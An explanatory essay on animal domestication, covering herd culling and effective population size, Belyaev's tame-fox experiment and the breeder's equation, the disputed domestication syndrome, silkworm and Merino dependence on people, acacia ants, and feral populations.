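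Herders can gain a lot of control over sheep by giving them a little food. Halstead and colleagues describe a flock of up to 80 sheep that ranged freely on Kythera in the 1960s. Now and then the owner brought them a donkey-load of hay "so they did not forget us", and they learned to come when they saw the donkey and heard a man shouting. In spring, when the owner wanted lambs for the Athens market, the whole flock sometimes followed the donkey and a borrowed tame ewe to the pen, drawn by food and company until the gate closed.

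Greek owners also separated young from their mothers for different reasons. One Cretan owner took an underweight kid from a first-time mother so that she would recover in time to mate with the others. Herders who wanted a tame goat captured a newborn and bottle-fed it, which was the most reliable method but took the most work. Some owners caught an adult male, castrated it, and released it for a few months until its meat lost its strong taste.

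Culling for temperament is harder to find in the archaeological record, but the Greek interviews include a clear case. One sheep in a small Cretan flock kept escaping from its pen, and a second had begun to copy it. The owner decided to slaughter the first sheep soon. This would stop its escapes, leave the second sheep with no example to copy and, if restlessness runs in families, make future lambs calmer. Losing an animal that escapes for good has much the same effect on the herd's breeding, because that animal can no longer pass on any inherited restlessness to the herd's young.

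### A worked herd

In a hypothetical group of 100 goat kids, 50 of each sex, herders kill 46 of the males before they breed and keep four, while 35 of the females live to have young. The female figure matches the upper end of the range at Ganj Dareh. The male figure is an assumption based on modern herders, who keep only a few. Going by the Ganj Dareh bones, 15 to 20 of the 50 males would still be alive at two and a half years, though not all of them would necessarily have bred.

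Every kid in the next generation has one father and one mother, so the four males supply half of that generation's genes, or 12.5% each on average. The 35 females supply the other half, about 1.4% each. Choosing one male therefore affects the herd almost as much as choosing nine females.

Geneticists describe this narrowing with the effective population size, the size of an ideal, evenly breeding population that would lose genetic variety at the same rate. For unequal numbers of males and females it is

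4 × males × females ÷ (males + females) = 4 × 4 × 35 ÷ 39 ≈ 14.

The herd has 39 breeding adults but loses genetic variety as fast as a herd of 14. If 35 males had bred, it would lose variety only as fast as a herd of 70.

The goats from Ganj Dareh and the neighbouring site fit this pattern. Daly and colleagues found a single lineage of Y chromosomes, which pass from father to son, but every major maternal lineage known in domestic goats today. The four genomes they could test closely each had at least one long stretch where both copies of the DNA matched, a sign that relatives had mated. In two, such stretches made up about 3% and 8% of the DNA tested. The samples are small, but they suggest few males fathered the herds.

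Whether killing males makes a herd calmer depends on which four the herders keep. Suppose they rate calmness out of ten, the kids average 5, and the four chosen males average 8. If the herders do not choose among the females, the parents average 6.5, and the next kids will average between 5 and 6.5, depending on how much of the difference is inherited. By picking four animals, the herders have changed the whole next generation without training or beating any of it.

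A visitor to this herd would see 35 adult females, four adult males and their young, and might not see anyone hit them. The 46 dead males would already be gone. Females are usually killed later, since herders who manage their animals closely tend to fatten old females for a few months and eat them. So herders use force on most of the animals at some point in their lives, but on very few of them on an ordinary day.

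### From trust to domination?

The zoologist Juliet Clutton-Brock defined domestic animals as those kept for profit by a community that has complete control of their breeding, territory and food. This definition fits a modern dairy farm well, but early herds less so. Zeder and Hesse think the Ganj Dareh goats still fed and moved much as wild goats did. The villagers controlled which goats survived, but complete control came later, where it came at all.

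The anthropologist Tim Ingold thinks that herders do dominate their animals, but he distrusts stories of human mastery over nature. In "From Trust to Domination", the opening essay in Manning and Serpell's *Animals and Human Society* (1994), he argues that Western scholars treat domestication as part of a larger story in which humans rise above nature and bring it under control. In that story, wild animals are out of control, feral ones resemble "convicts on the loose", and hunters live little better than the animals they chase.

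Ingold starts instead from what hunters believe. Among the Cree of northern Canada, a hunter depends on animals that can stay away. The hunter treats them with respect, wastes nothing, and hopes that they will offer themselves again. Ingold calls this trust, because the hunter relies on the animals without trying to compel them. A herder may care for animals more closely, but decides when they eat, move, mate and die. The animals cannot refuse, and Ingold compares their position to that of household slaves. His comparison is about power rather than cruelty, similar to Philip Pettit's point that even a kind master has his slave in his power.

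Critics have attacked the hunting half of this contrast. The anthropologist John Knight pointed out in 2012 that a hunter typically meets a given animal only once, when he kills it, which leaves little room for a relationship. Herders, by contrast, know their animals for years. Robert Brightman's *Grateful Prey* (1993), a study of the Rock Cree, describes hunters who at times killed far more than they needed because they believed that animals treated properly after death would return. Halstead and colleagues also cite research from several parts of the world finding that hunter-gatherers rarely spare game in order to have more later. Nor does the caribou consent to being killed, whatever the hunter believes.

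*Animal Domestication, World History and Multispecies Relations* (2026) describes how Vinciane Despret, Donna Haraway and Jocelyne Porcher reject the view that domestication is necessarily domination. A herder who knows each ewe, and whose ewes come when called, has a relationship with them that a hunter lacks, though a herder can feel affection for animals and still dominate them.

The criticisms weaken "trust" as a description of hunting far more than they weaken "domination" as a description of herding. The hunters at Asiab were no gentler than the villagers at Ganj Dareh, and a hunted goat probably died in more fear than a penned one. But a goat that escaped the hunters was out of their power, at least until they next met, while a penned goat was in its keepers' power every day, even when they did it no harm.

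### Did the animals gain by the bargain?

In *The Covenant of the Wild* (1992), the science writer Stephen Budiansky made the best-known case that animals, in evolutionary terms, chose domestication rather than having it imposed by people. He argued that a changing climate at the end of the Ice Age favoured curious, adaptable animals that were willing to live near people. Those animals got food and protection, and their descendants multiplied while their wild relatives dwindled. People now keep more than a billion each of cattle, sheep and goats. The last known aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, died in Poland in 1627.

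"Chose" is too strong a word, because natural selection can favour animals that stay near people without any animal agreeing to anything, least of all to what people will do with its offspring. The numbers also measure the success of a lineage, which can't feel anything. If the herd in the worked example grows tenfold, Budiansky's measure improves tenfold, but herders also kill 460 young males instead of 46.

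The early history also fits poorly with his idea of a bargain. The people of Aşıklı Höyük appear to have taken wild lambs and kids from the hills and shut them in, and the captives developed bad joints and miscarried. The free-ranging Greek flocks fit his account better, because a little hay or water was enough to keep them close.

Budiansky's best reply is that wild animals starve, freeze and get eaten, often in their first year, while critics compare domestic animals with an imaginary wild in which animals die old and content. The dwarf cattle at Psarades, in north-western Greece, support his argument. Their owners once kept them under their houses in winter, but most now fend for themselves, and wolves or winter hunger kill some of them. The free-ranging sheep on Kythera could weaken severely from ticks if nobody rounded them up and treated them.

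A well-kept ewe may easily have had a better life than her wild cousin, so herding did not necessarily leave animals worse off. But being better off does not mean that she consented, and the benefits were not shared equally. She got hay and protection from wolves, while her brother was killed at a few months old. She also had no way to hold her keepers to the arrangement, which they could change whenever they liked.

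### What "without overt coercion" can mean here

"Control achieved without overt coercion" is a fair description for an adult female on an ordinary day. She follows the others, comes for food, and may go for months without anyone forcing her to do anything except enter a pen. The description is false for the first captives, most of the males and the animals that kept escaping. Herders used the most force at capture, castration and slaughter, and much of it was used on animals too young to have bred. Where herders also spared the calmer animals, the killing helped make the next generation easier to handle, so later flocks were calm partly because of that force.

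## The Siberian fox experiment: selection for tameness

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev, head of the Institute of Cytology and Genetics in Novosibirsk, began breeding silver foxes only for tameness. Silver foxes are a dark form of the red fox, farmed for fur. His team recorded which foxes they bred and how the offspring behaved. Herders may have made their flocks calmer by killing troublesome animals, but they left no such records. Lyudmila Trut, who joined Belyaev as a student, did the testing and breeding and took over the experiment after his death in 1985. The breeding is now in its seventh decade, according to the American Association for Anatomy's *A Story Written Below the Skull* (2026).

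Belyaev thought that tameness came first in every domestication, because people had to be able to work with an animal before they could breed it for milk or wool. "I want to make a dog out of a fox," he told Trut, who recalls the remark in *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*. He could not have said so openly ten years earlier. He lost a post in Moscow in 1948 for defending orthodox genetics, and he spent the 1950s passing off his research as animal physiology.

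Dmitry Belyaev started with 30 males and 100 vixens, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. Trut (1999) explains in *Early Canid Domestication* that farmers had been caging and breeding foxes for decades, so these animals were already tamer than wild ones. This spared the team the hardest stage, which is bringing wild animals into captivity. When the team later tried to domesticate wild river otters, only eight of the 50 they caught contributed to the next generation, and only 14% of wild-caught rats left young that reached adulthood. Capture can therefore select very strongly before breeders choose any parents.

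### Selection without training

In the early tests, Trut wore gloves two inches thick. She stood by the closed cage, then opened the door and put a stick inside. Most foxes attacked or cowered at the back. A few stayed calm and watched, and she bred from those.

In the later, gentler test, an experimenter offered each pup food by hand while trying to stroke and hold it. The team tested pups monthly from the age of one month, each time once in a cage and once in an enclosure where the pup could go to the person or to other pups. They graded each pup at six or seven months. Class III foxes fled or bit when handled, Class II foxes tolerated handling but showed no friendliness, and Class I foxes wagged their tails and whined. By the sixth generation, the team had to add a higher grade, "elite", for pups that whimpered for attention and licked people's hands.

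In the years before 1999, typically no more than 4 or 5% of the males and about 20% of the females bred. The foxes lived in cages, each alone from the age of three months, and met people only briefly. Nobody trained them, punished them for biting or rewarded them for wagging their tails. The population changed because mostly the friendly foxes had pups.

Pups might still have learned friendliness from friendly mothers. To rule this out, Trut used a second line, which the institute had bred for aggression towards people since about 1970. She took pairs of vixens, one tame and one aggressive, each about a week pregnant, and moved some embryos from one to the other. Coat colour later showed which pups belonged to which vixen, and the pups behaved like their genetic mothers. In one litter, the tame foster pups tottered to the cage door, wagging their tails, whenever a person came near. The aggressive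 vixen growled, seized them by the neck and threw them back into the nest.

Later genetic work fits this. Popular Science's *The genes that turn wild animals into pets* reports that researchers compared the genomes of ten tame, ten aggressive and ten conventional farm foxes and found 103 regions that differed most between the groups. About 30 of these were in parts of the genome that earlier studies had linked to tame or aggressive behaviour in foxes. The conventional foxes are a slightly imperfect control, because commercial farms usually get rid of very aggressive animals too, as *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL* points out.

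Upbringing could add to what the foxes inherited. In 1974 Trut moved into a small house on the farm with Pushinka, a pregnant elite vixen. Pushinka was frantic at first and would not eat. Within weeks she was lying at Trut's feet and waiting at the door for her, and one July evening she ran barking at a stranger, who turned out to be the night guard. Breeding had made Pushinka able to form such a bond, but it took months of living together to develop.

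The experiment seems gentle only if one looks just at the foxes kept for breeding. Until money ran short in the 1990s, the institute covered most of its costs by selling the pelts of foxes it had culled. By 1999 the work had involved 45,000 foxes. The breeding herd had fallen from 700 to 100 in three years because the institute could no longer pay for feed or wages, and the foxes' friendliness gave them no say in this. Several tame foxes escaped for days at a time, but all of them came back, and Trut thought they probably could not have survived in the wild.

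### How fast selection works: the breeder's equation

Animal breeders predict the effect of selection with a short formula:

R = h² × S

The selection differential, S, is the average score of the chosen parents minus the average of their whole generation. The response, R, is the next generation's average minus the average of the parents' whole generation. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences parents pass on to their young. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is specific to a particular population in particular conditions. If foxes differed in calmness only because some had kinder keepers, h² would be 0, and selecting calmer parents would not make the next generation calmer.

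Trut's team used cross-breeding, fostering and embryo transplants to estimate that genes accounted for about 35% of the variation in how defensively farm foxes reacted to an experimenter. Suppose that h² is 0.35 and that foxes' tameness scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds score between 40 and 60. The tamest 5% of males will average about 70.6 and the tamest 20% of females about 64. Each sex counts for half, so the parents' average is 67.3, which is 17.3 points above the population average (S). The response is 0.35 × 17.3, so their offspring should average about 6 points above the original population.

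If nothing else changes, the average tameness score rises from 50 to 56 in one generation, 80 in five and about 111 in ten. By the sixth generation, an ordinary pup would be tamer than the tamest of a thousand founding foxes. Breeding can thus produce an animal that nobody could have found in the original stock. Foxes breed once a year, so ten generations take ten years, compared with about 250 years for ten human generations.

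The real foxes changed more slowly. The seventh-generation figure comes from Undark's *How to Tame a Fox and Build a Dog*, and the others come from Trut. If tameness follows a bell curve with a constant spread, the share of elite pups also indicates how far the average fox was from the elite standard, on the same scale as the example.

| Generation | Elite pups | Average fox, relative to the elite standard |
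|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2% | 21 points below |
| 7 | 10% | 13 points below |
| 10 | 18% | 9 points below |
| 20 | 35% | 4 points below |
| 30 to 35 | 70 to 80% | 5 to 8 points above |

Between the sixth and tenth generations, the average rose by roughly 11 points, compared with the 24 the formula predicts. Over the next ten generations, it rose by only about 5 points instead of 61. The formula works well for the next generation but poorly over twenty, for several likely reasons. Selection tends to reduce the variation it depends on. To avoid inbreeding, the team brought in foxes from commercial farms, which would have made the herd less tame each time. The team may also have had to select less strictly while the herd was small.

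In 2017, after 58 generations, the elite share was still about 70%, although Trut judged the foxes friendlier than ever. Even at this slower pace, selection took no longer than one person's working life to turn a population that mostly attacked or cowered into one that mostly sought people out.

### Floppy ears and white patches

Belyaev wanted to explain why domestic animals of many kinds share features their wild relatives lack, such as white patches, drooping ears, curled tails, shorter faces and longer breeding seasons. Darwin had noticed this pattern, which biologists now call the domestication syndrome. Belyaev suspected that selection for tameness produced all of it. He reasoned that tameness depends on hormones and brain chemistry, and that the genes governing those also help to time the growth of the embryo, so breeding for behaviour would change the body as well.

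The results seemed to support him. In the eighth to tenth generations, some pups had white patches, often a star on the face, and floppy ears and rolled tails appeared next. After 15 to 20 generations, some foxes had short legs, short tails and misaligned jaws. Tame pups also began to show fear at nine weeks or later instead of six, which gave them more time to get used to people. After 12 generations, their resting level of stress hormones was little more than half that of a control group, and it had halved again by about the thirtieth.

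Wilkins, Wrangham and Fitch (2014), in *The "Domestication Syndrome" in Mammals*, proposed that the neural crest links tameness to the physical changes that come with it. The neural crest is a group of cells in the early embryo that travel through the body and become, among other things, pigment cells, much of the face and jaws, and the core of the adrenal glands, which help drive the fear response. If tame animals are tame partly because fewer of these cells form, or because they travel late, their adrenal glands will be smaller and less active. Patches of skin far from where the cells started may also get no pigment, and there may be too little cartilage in the ears and too little bone in the snout. Trut had already found a similar effect in the gene behind the white star. It delays the movement of pigment cells in the embryo by about two days, and she thought the late cells may die.

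This elegant explanation would make white patches and floppy ears by-products of fearlessness, but it depends on these traits actually occurring together.

### The foxes from Prince Edward Island

Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, traced the Siberian foxes to Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where Charles Dalton and Robert Oulton got foxes to breed in captivity in the 1880s. By 1913 a breeding pair sold for 30,000 Canadian dollars. Breeders there selected for white markings and other unusual coats. Some adult foxes had floppy ears, and a photograph from 1922 shows the fur promoter Leo Frank cradling one of his foxes. In 1928 Frank supplied 65 pairs to start fox farming in Russia.

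Genetic evidence strongly supports this history. Rando, Alexander and colleagues examined DNA inherited through the mother in 369 foxes from ten farm populations and found only North American lineages, most of them consistent with eastern Canada (*Missing history of a modern domesticate*, 2024). Trut never hid that the founders came from farms, but popular accounts often left this out, and her own article for *Scientific American* has "wild foxes" in its title.

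Lord's team argued that a trait should meet three conditions to count as part of the syndrome. It should appear or spread when selection for tameness starts, be clearly more common in the selected population, and be more likely to occur in the tamer foxes within that population. No trait met all three conditions. The frequencies the team collected are much less striking than the photographs of dog-like foxes suggest.

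| Trait | Tame line | Unselected line | On Canadian farms earlier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% | Yes |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% | Not known |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% | Yes |
| Ears slow to stand up | 0.23% | 0.17% | Yes |

The famous floppy ears appeared in about one tame pup in 430, compared with one in 590 among unselected foxes. The records define the trait only as ears that still drooped after three weeks. *The domestication of the larynx*, a paper that favours the neural crest account, describes the dog-like traits as widespread in the tame line, but Trut's own 1999 article called them fairly rare.

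White patches and curled tails were more common in the tame foxes, but Lord's team offered two explanations that don't require a domestication syndrome. Foxes raise their tails when excited, so the curled tails may just show that friendly foxes are excited when a person arrives. White patches could have spread by chance, since gene frequencies can shift a long way in a small population and the foxes had passed through three bottlenecks (the first Canadian farms, the shipment to Russia and Belyaev's choice of founders).

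Zeder (2020), in *Straw Foxes*, objected that rejecting the syndrome because the founders already had some of the traits makes no sense. Trut and two colleagues also defended the experiment. Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, accepted some of the history but thought the three conditions too strict, because they exclude features that nearly all domestic animals share. Lord's team subtitled their *Reply to Zeder and Trut et al* (2020) "An Attractive Hypothesis in Need of Evidence".

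Zeder makes the stronger logical argument. Belyaev's theory requires selection for tameness to make the other traits more common, which can happen even if those traits already existed. Trut remembered most of the first foxes as aggressive enough to bite her hand severely, which is also evidence against the idea that the founders were already nearly tame. The docility of the one fox photographed in 1922 could have come from either breeding or patient handling.

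The evidence, though, favours Lord's team. Comparing one tame line with one unselected line is a single trial, however many foxes it includes, and chance could have produced the difference in white patches. Breeding several tame lines separately would settle the matter if white patches spread in all of them. The closest to a second trial is a line of rats that the same institute bred for tameness. Their behaviour changed within 13 generations, but when researchers mapped the genes involved, white spotting and low fear were not inherited together. *Exploring the Domestication Syndrome Hypothesis in Dogs* reported in 2023 that coat pigmentation did not predict levels of the stress hormone cortisol in dogs either.

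Gleeson and Wilson (2023), in *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome*, accepted the syndrome but rejected a single cause for it. Domestication changes the conditions of breeding in similar ways across many species. Females have less choice of mate, males fight each other less, food and predators no longer limit litters as they did, and captivity puts mothers under stress. These shared conditions could produce similar traits through different genes. This explanation fits herd animals well, because large horns are of little use to a ram when the herder picks the sires. It fits the foxes less well, because people caged both lines and arranged their matings, so changed breeding conditions cannot explain why the tame line had more white patches.

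Selecting foxes for tameness changed their behaviour, along with their stress hormones and the timing of their early development, which are both closely related to tameness. It may also have directly lengthened the breeding season, since chronic stress suppresses breeding in captive animals and the tame foxes were less stressed. The less a trait has to do with fear, the weaker the case that tameness produced it. Someone who breeds animals for one behaviour should expect side effects, but cannot predict them from a standard list.

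### Did tame animals get smaller brains?

The side effect that worries people most is that domestic animals typically have smaller brains for their size than their wild ancestors. Lesch, Kotrschal and colleagues (2022) note in *The expensive-tissue hypothesis may help explain brain-size reduction during domestication* that the neural crest is only indirectly connected with this reduction. The usual explanation is that an animal with a keeper no longer has to find food, win mates or avoid predators, so natural selection stops favouring a large brain, which takes a lot of energy to run.

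In 2021 Ana Balcarcel and colleagues compared the skulls of many cattle breeds with those of the extinct aurochs. Relative to body size, the domestic cattle had brains about a quarter smaller. Fighting cattle, which roam with little human contact and are bred for aggression, had larger brains than dairy cattle, which people handle every day. This fits the idea that close management, or selection for docility, shrinks the brain. But dairy and fighting cattle differ in many other ways, including the physical traits breeders selected for, so the comparison cannot show that human contact caused the difference.

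In *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, Lord, Larson and Karlsson doubt many older comparisons of brain size in domestic and wild animals because they used the wrong animals as the wild counterparts. Researchers had compared domestic horses with Przewalski's horses, which descend from early domestic horses, and sheep with a European wild sheep that is not their closest living wild relative. Dogs of average size do not differ significantly from modern wolves in brain size, and the reduction appears in giant breeds.

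Breeding experiments avoid this problem because both lines come from the same stock, but their results conflict. In *Selection for Reduced Fear of Humans Changes Brain and Cerebellum Size*, Gjøen, Cunha and Jensen (2023) studied red junglefowl from lines selected for ten generations for high or low fear of people. Brain and cerebellum size had shifted in the same direction as during chicken domestication.

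The tame Siberian foxes do not show the reduction in brain size usual in domesticated animals. In 2021 Erin Hecht and colleagues scanned the brains of 30 male foxes and found that both the tame and the aggressive lines had more grey matter than conventional farm foxes, with much of the increase in the same regions. Tameness as such did not enlarge those regions, because breeding for aggression had a similar effect. The result also fits the usual explanation for smaller brains, which is that domesticated animals lead easier lives than wild ones. All three groups of foxes lived in cages and ate what people brought them, so the tame foxes had no easier a life than the others.

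## Silkworms, Merino sheep and feral animals: dependence and the way back

Foxes that escape from fur farms can still thrive in the wild after more than a century of breeding in cages, as Lord and colleagues note. Domestic silkworms, however, depend on people for survival after more than 5,000 years with them, according to *A Review of the Implications of Heterozygosity and Inbreeding on Germplasm Biodiversity*. Regular feeding alone therefore does not make a population dependent. The animals must also lose an ability they would need without their keepers, or the places where they could use it.

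Domesticated animals lose abilities for several reasons. Natural selection stops maintaining abilities that keepers make unnecessary, as it may have done with large brains, and harmful mutations build up. Keepers can also select for the loss unintentionally, because a caterpillar that wanders off the tray does not get bred. Strong selection for something else, such as meat, can damage an ability as a side effect. These losses are all inherited, but an animal can also lack an ability because of how it grew up, in which case its young may still develop it.

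### What silkworms lost

Wild silkworms climb mulberry trees to feed, and when disturbed they stretch out stiffly and look like twigs. Domestic silkworms do neither, and the adult moths have wings but cannot fly.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Genetic Mapping of Climbing and Mimicry*, studied how silkworm caterpillars inherit climbing and twig mimicry. They crossed a wild female with a domestic male, and all the offspring climbed well and imitated twigs. They then crossed those offspring with domestic moths. They kept about 200 of the resulting caterpillars for about a week in boxes with too few leaves, underneath mulberry seedlings. Some caterpillars climbed about half a metre to the leaves each time the researchers put them back, while others always stayed in the box. The researchers also kept about 200 on branches and shook them. Some held the twig pose for at least ten seconds,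 and others went on eating even when touched.

The caterpillars in each test had grown up in the same conditions, so the differences were probably mostly inherited. One wild parent was enough to restore both behaviours, so a domesticated line can recover them as long as there are wild silkworms to breed with.

Domestic silkworms can still climb. They do so most when they are about to spin a cocoon or are infected with a certain virus, but they no longer climb to find food. The gene that Wang and colleagues think may be responsible for this change shows signs of selection in favour of the domestic version. Staying put on a tray may therefore have been an advantage, rather than a harmless fault that nobody bred out.

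Flight would be harder to restore, because any one of many faults can ground a moth and correcting a single fault does not make it fly. *Flight Muscle and Wing Mechanical Properties are Involved in Flightlessness* ruled out the explanation that breeders had simply made the moths too heavy by comparing females that could fly with males that could not. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A muscle-centered hierarchical breakdown underlies flight loss during silkworm domestication*, found that muscle cells were the most common cells in the developing wings of wild silkworms. Domestic silkworms had fewer of them, and those stopped developing early. Weakening any one of four genes in wild silkworms damaged their wings and flight muscles. When the researchers boosted one of the same genes in domestic silkworms, the wings got worse.

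### Sheep that need shearing

Wild sheep, such as the mouflon, shed their coats. Mouflon hair is about 5 cm long in December and 2 cm in summer, according to Mereu, Pirastru and colleagues (2024) in *Phenotype transition from wild mouflon to domestic sheep*. A sheep that sheds in the field loses wool its owner could have used, so people bred sheep that kept it. The best-known result is the Merino, a fine-woolled breed from Spain whose fleece grows all year and hardly sheds.

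This change can happen quickly. *Evolution of the sheep coat* (Jackson, Maddocks and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment on Wiltshire Horn sheep, a breed that moults in spring. Breeders selected for heavier fleeces, and after eight years wool grew continuously over 80% of the fleece. The breeders had only wanted more wool, but the sheep now also needed people to shear them.

In February 2021, a member of the public found a sick stray sheep in a forest north of Melbourne. Inquirer News' *Baarack from the brink* (2021) reports that nobody had shorn it for years. The sanctuary that took it in weighed the fleece at 35.4 kg, according to Edgar's Mission's *The Unbreakable Baarack!* (2021), while a modern woolled sheep typically carries 3 to 5 kg. Baarack, as the rescuers named the sheep, had evidently found food and water but had no way to get rid of its wool.

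Over generations, a feral flock can sometimes regain the ability to shed its wool, though an individual sheep cannot. In the 1860s, sheep that were probably Merinos escaped or were abandoned on Arapawa Island in New Zealand. By the 1980s, roughly 30 generations later, their descendants were shedding again, starting at the belly and neck, and rubbing to help the wool come off. Many had dark wool, and their fleeces weighed about half as much as those of Merinos in the 1860s.

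Jackson and colleagues think the change happened too fast to be explained by new mutations and natural selection in so small a population, and suggest that Merinos carry a hidden capacity to grow the old kind of coat. But natural selection can work without new mutations if the useful variants are already in the flock, and individual sheep with primitive coats still turn up among Australian Merinos. Either way, the island sheep had not completely lost the ability to shed. A population still has to survive long enough for selection to work, though, and Baarack's fleece suggests that the first few generations could be in danger.

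### Turkeys, bulldogs and broiler breeders

Some lines of domestic animals can look after themselves reasonably well from day to day but cannot reproduce without help. Commercial turkeys are the simplest case. Breeders selected them for breast meat until the males became too heavy and broad to mate reliably without hurting the females, so workers now collect semen by hand and inseminate the hens. Older, lighter breeds still mate naturally.

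Bulldogs have trouble giving birth because the puppies have large heads and the mothers have narrow hips. In 2010 Katy Evans and Vicki Adams published a survey of about 22,000 litters from 151 breeds in Britain. Vets had delivered 92% of Boston terrier litters by caesarean, 86% of bulldog litters and 81% of French bulldog litters. These rates probably overstate how many births would have failed, because breeders who expect trouble often book the operation in advance. Even so, a population of bulldogs without vets would lose many mothers and pups.

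Broiler breeders, the parents of the chickens people eat, carry the same genes for fast growth as their offspring but have to live much longer. If they eat as much as they want, many become fat and lame, more of them die, and the hens lay fewer good eggs. Keepers therefore give the growing birds perhaps a quarter to a half of what they would choose to eat, which leaves them hungry for much of their lives. The birds depend on this restriction even though it harms them. Meat birds mostly avoid this problem because people kill them at a few weeks old.

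These breeders wanted meat or a flat face, not helpless animals. Insemination, surgery and rationing let them keep selecting past the point where the animals would otherwise have stopped reproducing, and the resulting damage made that help necessary.

### When upbringing causes the loss

A captive animal's failure in the wild does not prove that it inherited the problem. Lord and colleagues note that among carnivores released by conservationists, those born in captivity are more likely than those born in the wild to die through contact with people. Captivity can reduce an animal's fear of people through its genes or its experience, and the death itself is little evidence of which was responsible. Separating the two takes an experiment like Lyudmila Trut's embryo swaps between tame and aggressive foxes.

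The clearest case of dependence that arises within a lifetime involves ants and trees rather than people. In Mexico and Central America, certain acacia trees house stinging ants that attack plant-eating animals and any plants that grow too close. The ants nest in the trees' hollow thorns. Workers feed on nectar from glands outside the flowers, and larvae eat small food bodies rich in protein and fat. *Host Plant Use by Competing Acacia-Ants* reports that these ants never nest anywhere else.

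Most sweet foods available to ants, such as plant sap, contain sucrose. Ants need the enzyme invertase to split it into smaller sugars they can use. Kautz, Lumbsch and colleagues (2009), in *How to Prevent Cheating*, found that workers of the acacia-defending species lack functioning invertase and avoid sucrose. Ants that live on acacias without defending them have the enzyme and prefer sucrose, as do ants with no tie to the trees. Larvae of the defending species also have the enzyme, so workers must lose it as they grow up. Acacia nectar suits these workers because the tree secretes invertase into it, which splits the sucrose and leaves none in the nectar they drink.

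In *Partner manipulation stabilises a horizontally transmitted mutualism* (2014), Martin Heil and colleagues tested whether the nectar itself causes this loss, which had looked like an ordinary adaptation by the ants to their food. They found that chitinase, one of the main proteins in the nectar, blocks the invertase in the ants' guts. It did so quickly even in cell-free gut fluid, so chitinase probably acts directly on invertase. When a newly adult worker drinks the nectar as her first meal, her invertase stops working, and she keeps feeding from the tree because she can no longer digest the usual alternatives.

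In Yong (2013), *Trees Trap Ants Into Sweet Servitude*, Heil compares the tree to a dairy whose lactose-free milk leaves customers unable to digest ordinary milk. The effect on the worker ant is irreversible. Heil admits that every biochemist he consulted told him "there is no way one of these enzymes can inhibit the other", so the mechanism was still unexplained. Corrie Moreau, an ant biologist, asks why young workers do not eat something else first. Heil answers that the nectar is the closest food, or that older workers feed it to them.

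The ants gain food and a home from the arrangement. But their sugar supply now depends on the health of one tree, which makes defending that tree worthwhile. Nepi, Grasso and Mancuso (2018), in *Nectar in Plant–Insect Mutualistic Relationships*, class such cases as mutualisms with a coercive component. They use the word loosely, because nothing threatens the ant. The effect is closer to felling the hollow trees in Kohl's nest-box example, except that the ant's other food is still available and the ant can no longer digest it.

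Grasso, Pandolfi and colleagues (2015) point out in *Extrafloral-nectar-based partner manipulation in plant–ant relationships* that the nectar makes it harder for ants to return to living without the tree. Yet every larva starts with a working enzyme. A generation of workers raised on other food would presumably keep it, whereas a domestic silkworm raised in a mulberry tree would still not climb to reach food. The ants would still have to find another nest and other food for their larvae, because the tree provides these as well as sugar.

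### What a population needs to leave

Feralization is the evolution of a domestic population back to living without people. A barn cat that is hostile to people is not feral in this sense if it still depends on the barn. *Getting Back to Nature* (Gering, Incorvaia and colleagues, 2019) uses "feral" more broadly, for free-living animals with mainly domestic ancestors, including some that people still feed occasionally. Populations that manage without people have usually kept enough of the abilities they need, had somewhere to go, and had no better-adapted competitor to keep them out.

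Horses kept most of what they needed to live without people, and herds without keepers still find grass and raise foals. Pigs also kept enough to thrive in the wild despite heavy culling, and free-living pigs do an estimated $800 million of damage a year in the United States. Gering and colleagues suspect that some of the traits farmers bred for, such as fast growth and large litters, are useful outside the farm. Domestic silk moths fail at the first step, surviving without keepers. Their wild relatives live on mulberry trees in China, but domestic caterpillars do not climb the trees for food.

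Whether polecats depend on people can vary with habitat, even when the animals' abilities are the same. Most of those that live around farms and rubbish dumps go there for the plentiful prey, and are free to leave because they could live without it. In the coldest parts of their range, however, polecats need warm buildings to survive the winter.

Cats are the best evidence for the effect of competitors. Lord and colleagues found no self-sustaining population of house cats away from human surroundings anywhere in the cat's original range in Eurasia. In Australia, cats sustain themselves even in the remote Gibson Desert, though at low densities. Lord and colleagues attribute the difference to the absence of the cat's natural competitors in Australia. *Impact of feralization on evolutionary trajectories* (Nieto-Blázquez, Gómez-Suárez and colleagues, 2024) links the genomes of feral cats on Dirk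 Hartog Island, off Western Australia, to those of domestic and European cats, so the island's cats are not descended from a special wild stock. Australia also differs from Eurasia in prey and climate, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of competitors. But it fits with Spengler's memory of forest cats in upstate New York, which became rare once coyotes returned.

Something similar seems to have happened with mice in the Near East at the end of the Ice Age. House mice displaced the local Macedonian mice when people settled in more permanent camps, and the Macedonian mice came back when people began to move around more. House mice could apparently outcompete them only where people stayed in one place.

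Dingoes had all three advantages. They descend from domestic dogs that reached Australia between 3,000 and 8,600 years ago, where they found plenty of prey and no wolves. Most free-living dogs elsewhere still need to live around people.

### Old traits and new genes

Many early naturalists thought that feral animals simply turn back into their wild ancestors, but Darwin had doubts, and the evidence is mixed. Dingoes hunt and live together more like wolves than dogs, and feral chickens on the Hawaiian island of Kauai sit on their eggs more, like wild junglefowl, according to *Genomic regions under selection in the feralization of the dingoes*. Semi-feral sheep in Tibet have regained features of their wild ancestors, and *Whole-genome sequences of 89 Chinese sheep suggest role of RXFP2* reports rapid evolution in a gene that affects their horns.

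Feral mammals have mostly not regained the brain size lost during domestication. Gering and colleagues report that studies of many feral mammals found no increase. Dingoes are the exception, with larger brains than domestic dogs of similar size, though dog breeds vary so much that the comparison is difficult. In pigs released in the Galápagos about a century ago, the proportions of some brain regions have changed, but overall brain size has not. Dingoes have been feral for far longer than most populations, so the others may need more time.

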